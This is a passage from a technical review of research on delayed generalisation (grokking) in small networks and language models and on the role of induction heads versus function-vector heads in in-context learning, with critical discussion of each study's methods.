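Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1 shortens the delay roughly as the formula predicts. Higher values keep the weights too small for the usual delay to occur. The failures at 0.01 are less informative, because those runs lasted only 15,000 steps and the formula predicts a delay of over 100,000. In another task, where the network had to find three relevant bits in a longer string, the weights grew after memorisation instead of shrinking. The formula predicts no delay in that case, and none of the 15 runs had one.

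The law predicts individual delays less well. In 60 runs with the same settings, its predictions were wrong by 34.6% on average and nearly always too long. The delay between memorising and generalising was about 3.5 times as long for multiplication modulo 97 as for addition, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the larger ratio between the two sums. But the logarithm of that ratio was about 3.2 for multiplication and 2.6 for addition, which would make the delay only about a fifth longer. The law allows for an unknown constant factor, which would have to differ considerably between the two tasks to explain the rest of the difference.

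The assumption that the gradient hardly matters is also doubtful. Weight decay alone would shrink each weight by 0.1% per step, and so the sum of squared weights by about 0.2%. The measured rate for the sum was 0.14%, so the weights shrank more slowly than they would under weight decay alone, probably because the gradient was still counteracting changes that would worsen the fit to the training examples. Truong and colleagues conclude that their optimiser speeds up the shrinking, but they compare 0.14% with the 0.1% rate for individual weights.

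Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2024, in which the network first fits its examples by lazy training and generalises only later, when it moves to rich training. This explanation requires the network's representations to change, whereas explanations based on weight decay require its weights to shrink. The two kinds of explanation could both be right about the same run, and the lazy-to-rich account is compatible with the gradual growth of the rotation circuit.

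### Which ingredients are necessary?

Delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation without regularisation, but their runs were only 40,000 steps long. In their experiments, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. They also suggest that instabilities in the optimiser may act as hidden regularisation in runs without weight decay. Truong and colleagues exclude such runs from their theory.

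Simpler models can help show what delayed generalisation does not require. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that does not use a neural network. They also caused it on algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant dimensions to the data.

*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses one of the simplest possible cases, a model that calculates w·x + b for an input x and uses the sign of the result to assign x to one of two classes. The model has no layers, no internal representations to adapt and no weight decay. A straight boundary through the origin separates the classes, so the ideal value of b is zero.

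After this model has classified every training example correctly, its weights w keep growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. If n₊ of the training points closest to the boundary belong to one class and n₋ to the other, b ends up near ½ ln(n₊/n₋), which is zero only when the numbers are equal. The learned boundary is then off-centre by |b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Since ‖w‖ grows so slowly, this error takes an extremely long time to disappear.

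When the test points were all close to the true boundary, accuracy on them rose, then fell to as low as 50%, and recovered only after 100,000 epochs or more. With equal numbers of nearby training points in each class, there was no such delay. There was also hardly any delay when the test points came from the same distribution as the training data, and the model was almost perfect on them within about 100 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues say that this is not grokking in its usual form, because the long delay depends on choosing unusually difficult test points.

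Even so, the linear model shows that a long delay does not require depth, weight decay or a change in representations. Its weights grow and it has no representations to change, so neither shrinking weights nor a move from lazy to rich training can explain its delay. Either explanation could still be right for transformers that learn arithmetic. Similar curves can have different causes, and "delayed generalisation" may describe several phenomena. In both kinds of model, training keeps slowly changing the model after it has fitted the training examples, and those changes affect performance on unseen examples much more than on the training examples.

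Delayed generalisation seems to require a limited training set in the transformer experiments. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, using new random examples at every step. It almost never saw the same pair twice, so it could not memorise them, and its losses on seen and unseen examples did not differ. The loss still dropped abruptly several times as the network learned to produce different digits of the answer. When they limited the network to 700 examples, the delay returned. Jeffares and van der Schaar's complaint that grokking occurs mostly on small artificial datasets therefore applies to the delay, but abrupt learning does not depend on a small dataset.

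## The search for delayed generalisation in language model training

In the experiments on small tasks, the delay was the time between a network succeeding on equations it had seen many times and succeeding on the rest of the same table. Language model training offers no such comparison, because a model reads most of its text about once. That text also mixes web pages, code, books and scientific articles, which the model may learn at different speeds. Developers train the model to predict tokens but judge it on benchmarks, so no test set matches the training data.

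There are reasons to expect no delay in language models. When Nanda's team gave a small network new addition problems at every step, the delay disappeared. Even when a network sees the same equations repeatedly, a larger table can make the delay less reliable. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of model sizes with a consistent delay narrows as the modulus grows. With moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested had a delay in all ten runs. Researchers looking for delayed generalisation in a language model have to redefine it first, and whether they find it depends heavily on the definition.

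### Delays in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They first reported the study in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) and published the final version as *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026). They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from a training run of about 1.1 million steps and 5 trillion tokens. In each of four domains (mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry), they sampled 10,000 passages from the training data and tested the model on a related benchmark.

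They counted a passage as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each domain, so that 20–25% of passages qualified before the end of training. They counted a benchmark question as learned once the model answered it correctly and made at most one mistake on it afterwards. The raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, so they first fine-tuned each one lightly. They also discarded the 10% of questions that the model was most likely to have seen in training.

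Li and colleagues found no single moment at which the model generalised, and they say that the synchronised jump seen in small networks does not occur here. They therefore looked for "local" delays. They grouped passages by when the model memorised them and questions by when it learned them, then paired the groups so as to maximise the similarity of their text. These are the four pairs they plotted, all from mathematics:

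| Loss on passages settles (step) | Accuracy on paired questions settles (step) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

They concluded that harder material takes longer to memorise and then longer again to generalise.

### Changes in routing

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores the parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. A passage's pathway is the layer-by-layer list of the experts used most for that passage.

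Li and colleagues compared two pathways by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Pathways were similar early in training, grew apart as the model memorised passages, and became more similar again after the loss had settled. The early layers changed most, while pathways in the last layer kept diverging. The team also compared the experts a passage used in neighbouring layers, and this measure too kept changing after the loss had settled. They took this as a sign that the model was replacing separate solutions with shared ones.

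Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 for the distance between pathways and 0.92 to 0.99 for the second measure, while training and validation loss correlated weakly or inconsistently. But the team used only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its lasting rise, so each correlation rests on fewer than ten points. Any two quantities that drift steadily late in training will correlate strongly over so few points. The direction of the second result is also unclear. The published formula gives higher values to more erratic routing, yet the team interprets the measure's positive correlation with accuracy as evidence of smoother routing.

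The changes in pathways could instead come from load balancing, the pressure during training to spread tokens evenly across experts. Li's team answers that the distance between mathematics and code pathways fluctuated without a downward trend, and that evenness of routing explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. The team also trained a second model, with 55 million parameters, on about 25 billion tokens and found the same routing changes. The routing measures again correlated with benchmark accuracy, this time without fine-tuning. This is reasonable evidence that the routing pattern is not peculiar to OLMoE. However, the team did not report paired delays for the smaller model, so the experiment does not replicate the main finding.

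### Low loss on unseen text

The largest problem with the OLMoE study is its definition of memorisation. For chemistry, the team tried loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, which is far from reciting the passage.

The first group in the table counts as memorised at step 5,000, less than 0.5% of the way through training. If the data were in random order and the model was trained on them about once, more than 99% of the passages in that group had not yet appeared in training. The model's low loss on those passages must come from what it had learned from other text, and in the small-task experiments this would count as generalisation.

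A rough calculation of storage capacity supports this. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 25 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model. If such a model memorised a fifth of 5 trillion tokens, it would have about a fortieth of a bit for each memorised token. The estimate may not apply exactly to mixture-of-experts models, but the shortfall is very large.

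Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation, but reply that it differs from succeeding at new tasks, which is what they want to explain. The distinction is fair, but it changes the finding. The study compares when a model becomes good at predicting a kind of text with when it can answer related questions, and there is little reason to expect the two to coincide. Goedecke makes a similar point in the blog post *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, arguing that models plausibly need to memorise a certain amount of material before they can generalise from it, so ordinary learning will look like grokking.

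### Delays that the method could create

The sharp rise in accuracy within each pair partly results from how the questions were grouped. Each group consists of questions that the model began to answer reliably at the same checkpoint, so the group's average accuracy has to jump at that point, even if learning across the whole benchmark is gradual.

The pairing can also produce delays. The team focused on passages memorised early because these left more checkpoints to study afterwards. The four groups in the table settled at step 186,000 on average. If they were paired at random with questions learned at any of the first nine checkpoints, those questions would settle at step 491,000 on average, giving a mean delay of about 305,000 steps. The mean delay in the table is 335,000 steps.

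The table matches later passages with later questions in perfect order, which random pairing would do only one time in 24. But simple passages may resemble simple questions, and a model could learn both first without one causing the other. A useful control would be to repeat the analysis with shuffled pairs, or with held-out passages from the same sources.

The checkpoints are also about 120,000 steps apart. In the first pair, accuracy settled somewhere between steps 5,000 and 125,000, so the true delay could be close to zero. The gap between checkpoints cannot explain the longer delays.

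Fine-tuning also complicates the mathematics results. Li's team fine-tuned each checkpoint on mathematical problems, so the scores partly reflect how well a checkpoint responds to fine-tuning. For commonsense questions, the team found that doubling the size of the fine-tuning update hardly changed the correlations. This shows that fine-tuning capacity mattered little, but it doesn't show that the delays would appear without fine-tuning.

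### Grammar in small dense models

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raised the fine-tuning objection and also criticised the OLMoE study for having no validation set. They designed an experiment closer to the original, using dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens of web text, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

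The team tested models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. For each pair, the team identified the shortest phrase containing the difference and the context needed to judge it, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. The delay is the number of training steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on unexposed ones.

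BLiMP has 67 sets of sentence pairs. The team excluded sets that the model learned almost immediately or never learned well, sets without a suitable short phrase, and sets with too few exposed pairs. This left six sets. The table gives the delays for the 60-million-parameter model with three random seeds.

| Grammatical contrast | Example | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
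| Determiner and noun, first set | this sketch / this sketches | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | – | 883 / 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject and verb, first set | Paula references / Paula reference | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, second set | students perform / student perform | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participle | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
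| Sentences with "there is" | there is soon to / there is willing to | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

Muckatira and colleagues randomly split each set 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, to check that the delays were not an accident of how the pairs were divided. In five of the six sets, the delays were longer than chance would explain in at least two seeds. The team dropped the sixth set and reported delays across five phenomena, but five out of six is the fairer summary. The other model sizes generally showed the same order, with exposed pairs first.

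The random splits do not rule out word frequency as the cause of the delay. Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens of web text probably contain more common words than phrases that do not. A model may need longer to learn that a rare noun is plural, so the delay may have nothing to do with memorising the other phrases. Splitting the pairs into groups with equally common words would test this. The team also counted exposure over all 2,000 steps, so a phrase could count as exposed even if it first appeared after the model had learned the contrast.

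The delay also differs from the original phenomenon because the model was still learning quickly throughout, with its loss on web text falling from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000. In the arithmetic experiments, the network had already fitted its training examples and reached a training loss close to zero before it generalised. The delays here are also only a few hundred steps long, compared with almost a million in the best-known arithmetic run.

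Muckatira's team also looked for changes inside the model. The number of bits the model needed to encode the unexposed grammatical phrases fell mostly during the delay. A few attention heads also began to attend much more strongly from the word that differs to the word that determines its form. In the first determiner set, the average attention from noun to determiner rose by 0.81 in one head, out of a possible 1. But the attention comparison starts at step 100 in every case, when the model has barely begun to train, so it doesn't separate changes during the delay from earlier learning.

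### Memorisation and reversals in larger dense models

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word memorisation in dense models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They used passages that Pythia models can reproduce exactly for 32 tokens when given the preceding text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on memorised passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1,000 steps. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for over 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, and its BLiMP accuracy was levelling off at about the same time.

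Memorisation and basic grammar therefore developed together, with no long delay between them. Eichin and colleagues did not test whether memorising particular passages helps with related tasks later, so a delay of the kind reported for OLMoE remains possible. But their results suggest it is too simple to say that models generally memorise first and generalise later.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found a more serious complication, which is that a model's score on some tests can collapse and recover during training. One test prompt contained simple arithmetic problems whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. For the next problem, 68 − 60, a model could continue the pattern with 4 or do the subtraction and answer 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% on this kind of test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7%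 after 2.21 trillion. Similar reversals occurred on other tests and in a second family of models, while the training loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

The reversals also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. A single training step had almost no effect, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the reversals but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general methods compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which one the network uses. Larger models generalised more often but still had reversals on harder tests.

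OLMoE's checkpoints are about half a trillion tokens apart, 25 times the gap between neighbouring checkpoints in this example, so a study that uses ten of them could miss many reversals. This is less worrying for Li's team because scores on ordinary benchmarks are stable, but fine-tuning may reveal differences between checkpoints. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, an OLMo 3 checkpoint taken at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while one taken at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%.

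Some people argue that current language models have never gone through the transition seen in small networks. Gwern's speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training far larger networks under conditions meant to trigger it. As Goedecke explains it, this means using relatively little data, the opposite of current practice. He also mentions contrary evidence from four years of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train good models on very small datasets, and from an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data. Neither produced a great leap in generalisation. A supporter could reply that those models were too small or that their training stopped too early, which makes the idea hard to refute without a very expensive training run.

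### How much has carried over

Of the four things that may carry over, only the occurrence of delayed generalisation has any support, and only under looser definitions. Language models do well on some material before they do well on related material, and the grammar experiment shows this more convincingly than the OLMoE study. Neither study shows a model fitting its training examples and then, much later, succeeding on matched unseen examples. The lengths of the delays do not carry over from arithmetic, and nobody has shown that a formula such as Truong's delay law predicts them in pretraining. The routing and attention changes are compatible with a shared mechanism, but no one has found a general circuit in a language model that develops while the model still relies on a memorised solution and then replaces that solution, as the rotation circuit does in modular addition.

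## Intervention experiments on the attention heads behind in-context learning

Researchers first described induction heads in toy transformers and then found them in much larger language models, which makes them a good test of whether a mechanism carries over. Researchers disagree about what these heads do in the larger models. In-context learning is a model's improvement at a task from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In 2022, a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In 2025, ablations on models with up to 7 billion parameters suggested that a different set of heads is mainly responsible.

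### How an induction head works

Suppose a text begins with "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D". If the name is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "urs" next. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction together.

A head decides where to attend by comparing vectors. It turns the residual stream at the current position i into a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and the stream at each position j up to i into a key, k_j = W_K x_j. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the attention weights are

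A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

so the head takes most of its information from positions whose keys match its query.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token at this position | Mr | D | urs | ley | … | Mr | D |
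| Token copied from the position before | – | Mr | D | urs | … | … | Mr |

The induction head, in the second layer, builds its query at position 51 from the current token, "D", and its keys from the copied tokens in the bottom row. The query matches the key at position 3 because "D" came just before that position. The head attends to position 3 and copies the token there, which raises the logit for "urs". One step later, the same procedure gives "ley". When nothing matches, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

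The circuit needs two layers because the key at position 3 has to contain information from position 2. In a one-layer model, a key can depend only on the token at its own position and on the position itself. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none can use another's output. A one-layer model can still learn that "urs" is likely after "D" if "urs" has already appeared in the text, but it can learn such patterns only for pairs of tokens that often occurred together in training. An induction head does not depend on such statistics. Elhage and colleagues showed this by testing induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions.

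*What Survives the Reset* (2026) confirms the dependence between the two types of head in a deeper language model. Removing both of the model's previous-token heads lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They could not trace the circuit through the weights of the larger models, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. This definition applies to models of any size, but heads that meet it may work differently. In GPT-2, the team saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier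 head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

The team measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In the larger models, this difference was less than 0.15 early in training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, briefly became steeper (the "bump"). One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads, and developed little in-context learning.

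Individual predictions also changed in line with the theory. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and a head that copies earlier text would predict "Dursley" again.

Still, two changes that happen at the same time may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the model might be learning to combine heads from different layers at that point, which would make other mechanisms possible too. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, spaced increasingly far apart.

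To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the position before:

k_j ← σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_(j−1)

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a single layer can do the work of both heads. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without the change. Because the change was small and aimed at one mechanism, the result is much better evidence than the coincidence in timing, at least for small models.

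The team also removed heads from finished small models. In those without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP blocks, the ablations were less conclusive, because attention heads and MLP blocks might produce some of the effect together. The team had no ablations for its larger models. It rated its evidence that induction heads are responsible as follows:

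| Share of in-context learning | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The team also found heads in the large models that did more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head attended to the matching word in an earlier translation of the sentence. Another worked on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, whereas a head that ignored the four types would put about 25% there. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore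 suggested that large models use the same circuit to match things that are similar rather than identical. But they had selected these examples, and a head can attend to the right place without the model depending on it.

The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this measure captures what makes large models good at learning from prompts. Large models had a lower loss throughout, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that lowering the loss by a fixed amount is probably harder when it is already lower, so large models could have additional mechanisms that don't change the score.

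### Why induction heads form suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on models throughout training. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP blocks on sequences of two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, as the model guessed between the two labels it had seen, then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

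All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Removing the strongest lowered performance by about one percentage point, and removing any other one had almost no effect. With the other seven removed, the strongest head alone reached 98%, and several others also did well on their own. The heads could replace one another, like the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, so removing one at a time understated what each could do. A network trained with only one working head in its second layer also learned the task, but more slowly.

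To find out why the change is sudden, the team fixed parts of the circuit in their finished form from the start of training, which they call clamping, and let the rest learn. A simplified version of their toy model shows the reasoning. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, abc, and the target is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc)

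If all three numbers start at 0.1, the initial rate is about 0.01, so the loss barely changes at first. As the numbers grow, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss drops suddenly. If b and c are fixed at 1, the initial rate is 0.9, about 90 times as high, and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

Singh and colleagues found that giving the model a perfect previous-token attention pattern hardly changed the shape of the loss curve. When they fixed the whole output of the first layer, the sudden change in loss came after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The curve was smooth when only the copying step was left to learn. They concluded that three parts of an induction head have to develop together: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the result. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. Matching took longer to learn when there were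 more image classes, and copying took longer when there were more labels. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, but they did not train any language models.

Nanda's team measured checkpoints and found gradual progress underlying a sudden change. Clamping adds to this by showing which parts of a network slow the development of others.

### A proof for a simplified task

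Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified a similar task until they could analyse it mathematically. The prompt lists N items, each paired with a label, then repeats one of the items, and the model has to give that item's label. Their two-layer transformer has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors for items and labels, which comes to 114,688 weights when D = 64.

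Training can provably move these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large D is. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that every step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, and that rotating the data does not change its probability. Because rotations leave the data distribution unchanged, they must also leave the average gradient unchanged, which rules out almost every pattern of weights.

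Only three of the 19 directions allowed by the team's proof grew large in experiments. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does. The second makes the final item attend to the label whose copied item matches it, and the third outputs that label. When the team allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in nearly the same way, and slightly faster.

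Muşat and colleagues also proved that the time the head takes to form is proportional to N², where N is the number of pairs, if only these three directions can change, the vectors are all perpendicular, and the question is always about the last pair. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the head take about four times as long to form. The parts develop in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. Untrained attention averages everything in the prompt, and the correct label's share of that average is proportional to 1/N. The model first learns to output this average, which lowers its loss a little and takes a time proportional to N. The matching step develops next. It takes a time proportional to N² because the first layer still returns only a faint trace of the right item, which makes the gradient proportional to 1/N². Once these two parts work, the previous-token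 step has a strong gradient and develops quickly.

Outputting the average is a crude solution that models learn before the good one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found similar stages in transformers trained on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one. The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared in the prompt, and then suddenly began to take into account which symbols had followed which. The experiments suggest that the simpler solution delays learning the better one.

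### Timing in language models

Ordinary text gives a different result for the effect of context length. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters using many combinations of batch size and context length, and added existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. The number of training steps before induction heads began to form followed the formula

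U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the context length therefore means that the heads form after about 35% fewer steps, while Muşat's result says that they should take four times as many.

A difference between the two tasks probably explains this. In Muşat's task, a longer prompt adds more wrong answers, and the model learns from only one prediction per prompt. In language modelling, the model learns from a prediction at every position, so a longer context gives it more to learn from at each step. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier formation to this larger number of tokens per step. Longer passages also contain more repeated pairs of tokens, but when they varied the amount of repetition separately, more repetition made the heads stronger without clearly changing when they began to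 form. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. The proof is still valid for its own task, but applying it to language model training would predict the opposite effect of context length from the one observed.

The PolyPythias curves left open whether the number of steps or the number of tokens determines when something happens in training. For induction heads, the formula shows that neither does so alone. Doubling the batch size means that the heads begin to form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference, so in this case the predicted timing does carry over from small models to larger ones. With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads begin to form after about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens.

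The formula may be less accurate for models trained differently. Olsson's small models used about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per batch, for which the formula predicts the change at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson's team saw it at 1 to 3 billion. Those models had a longer context than any that Aoyama's team trained, and their learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens. The formula does not include the learning rate, so its constants may depend on that rate.

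*What Survives the Reset* tested whether forming induction heads early helps a model in the long run. It gave models a short round of training before the main one. Compared with models that skipped this round, their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 45% lower after 10 million words of the main training text, but only 1% lower after 300 million. Transplanting one induction circuit, including its previous-token heads, into a model with otherwise random weights gave about 80% of the benefit after 30 million words. The circuit was therefore responsible for most of the head start, which faded as ordinary training gave the other models the same ability.

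### Function-vector heads

Most of these experiments measured how well models predict text or copy labels, but "in-context learning" usually means the ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested which heads this ability depends on. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2.

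They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which two other teams had discovered shortly before. The output of a function-vector head encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Suppose a prompt pairs words with their opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short". The experimenter averages a head's output over many prompts of this kind. Next, the experimenter shuffles the answers in a new prompt, so that the examples no longer show what the task is, and replaces the head's output with the saved average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

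S = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, average pasted in) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over many tasks, then compared the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores in each model with the 2% that had the highest induction scores. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

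This relationship can make an ablation study misleading. In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, removing the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But some of the removed heads also had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads, replaced each head's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

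With this control, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types of head mattered about equally, so a researcher who tested only models of that size would have had no reason to prefer either explanation.

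### Two measures of in-context learning

Most of the conflict with the 2022 study comes from what the researchers measured. Olsson's team used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest calling the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt measured both in the same models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy.

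This makes sense given what the two kinds of head do. Names and phrases recur in long texts, so copying makes later tokens easier to predict. In the example with opposites, the answer to the last question usually does not appear in the prompt, so a head that copies earlier tokens cannot supply it. The model has to infer the task and apply it to a new word.

The two studies still partly disagree. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson's ablations had their clearest effect in small models. This could be because Olsson's smallest models had fewer layers and some had no MLP blocks, or because Olsson's ablations did not exclude heads that also had high function-vector scores. In larger models, the advantage of induction heads on the token-loss difference shrank with size, so they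 may account for less of even this kind of in-context learning as models grow.

The way the researchers selected heads also favours function-vector heads in the few-shot test. They chose function-vector heads because their outputs raised the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Using different tasks for selection and testing prevents the results from depending on particular tasks, but both sets are few-shot tasks. The size of the gap between the two types therefore partly reflects how well each selection score picks out heads that matter for few-shot tasks, though this does not explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

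The remaining heads may also have compensated for the removed ones, since heads easily replaced one another in Singh's experiments. Removing up to 20% of heads at once makes this less likely than removing them one at a time, but function-vector heads with some ability to copy were left in place by design. The experiment therefore shows that large models can perform few-shot tasks without the other induction heads, but not that copying is unnecessary for those tasks.

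### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Induction heads and function-vector heads may be connected in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each Pythia model's 143,000-step training run. Induction heads appeared by about step 1,000, which is compatible with Aoyama's formula because the formula gives the point when they start to form. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads were strong, and it also kept improving.

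Many of the heads that ended training as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. Induction may be an easily learned mechanism that some heads later replace with a more useful one. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs at the end of training and have lower induction scores because their attention is divided. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the ablations, because function-vector heads without high induction scores were important on their own. The first does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

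Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Singh's team built its clamping software for this kind of intervention but used it only on toy transformers. Until someone runs the experiment in a language model, the claim that induction heads help function-vector heads form rests on the order in which they appear.

### Models that reuse their layers

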